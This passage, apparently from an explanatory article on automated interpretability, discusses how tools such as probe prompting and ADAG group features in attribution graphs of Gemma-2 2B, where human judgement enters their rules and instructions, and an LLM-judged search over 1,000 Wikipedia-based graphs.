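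Khan and colleagues left out two tasks based on a famous circuit because the language models might have memorized the published explanation. The Dallas example raises the same concern, because so many papers discuss Dallas, Texas and Austin that a recent language model may be able to produce the expected groups without reading the features. A fair test of automatic grouping would use unpublished mechanisms, or models in which researchers have planted a mechanism.

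### Where the judgement goes

Automation moves human judgement from individual features to the procedure. In probe prompting, much of that judgement is in the rules. The researchers adjusted the thresholds on a few trial graphs, then fixed them for the main experiments. Small changes to the thresholds have little effect, since moving any one of the four main ones by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features.

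The number of roles is a bigger choice. When Birardi and Paulo used statistical methods to look for natural clusters among about 8,000 features, the methods yielded 8 to 13 types instead of four. They regard their four roles as a deliberately coarse version of these types.

The rules also reflect the model and language they were made for. Only features in layer 7 or later can count as "say X" features, a cutoff that fits Gemma-2 2B but would need to change for a deeper model. The program recognises function words from a list of 87 English tokens, and it produced incoherent groups on a French prompt until the researchers added French words to the list.

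The main decisions in *ADAG* are the similarity measure, the number of clusters and the set of prompts. If a user requests 64 clusters for a question about one city, the program produces 64, whether the model uses five important steps or fifty. This is one reason the paper's Dallas diagram contains so many weak clusters about other states.

Patel and colleagues put their judgement into several pages of instructions. These set the goal of "a cohesive attribution graph", limit group names to five words, and tell the model to drop any group with no clear connection to the reasoning. The instructions for the first pass forbid groups for grammatical patterns "under any circumstances". These rules are sensible ways to get a readable diagram, but they also bias the result towards a tidy explanation. If the model being studied relied on an odd grammatical cue, the rules could remove the evidence.

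The examples in the instructions include "say California" and neighbouring states, so the researchers probably developed the instructions with questions like the capital-city ones in mind. That may partly explain the good result on capitals and the poor one on addition.

Written rules still have an important advantage over a person's private choices because other researchers can read them, rerun them and change one at a time to see what happens. A "Texas" group that appears under three different sets of instructions is better evidence than one annotator's diagram. This is practical because ten versions of a heavily pruned graph would cost about 50 cents.

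### Searching a thousand graphs

The low cost also lets researchers look for interesting mechanisms without choosing prompts by hand. Patel and colleagues took 1,000 Wikipedia passages that each stop mid-sentence. They kept only places where Gemma-2 2B's most likely next word was correct, had a probability of at most 80%, and was not a word like "the". After the program had grouped the features, GPT-5.4 rated every graph from 1 to 10 on five criteria. The researchers used these ratings to pick 10 graphs for human review and found two of them interesting.

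One passage said that a highway "begins to follow the North", and the model continued with "Fork". The graph had several groups about rivers, although the text had not mentioned water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", and they suggest that it was planning ahead. This is possible, but the river features may only have been helping to choose "Fork", a common word in river names. Steering those features and checking whether the later words change would help distinguish the two explanations.

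In the other passage, about an Academy Award, the word after "Best" was "Animated". There were separate groups for animation, documentaries and other categories, which suggests that the model was processing several possible answers in parallel.

The criteria for the search came largely from Anthropic's earlier case studies. They reward hidden intermediate steps, competing answers and abstract concepts, and the instructions give the step through Texas as an example. A fifth criterion covers anything else of interest, but a judge with these instructions is most likely to find more mechanisms of the kinds people already know.

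Nobody reviewed the 990 graphs the judge rejected, so two in a thousand is not an estimate of how often such graphs are interesting. Reading a random sample of the rejected graphs would show how much the search missed.
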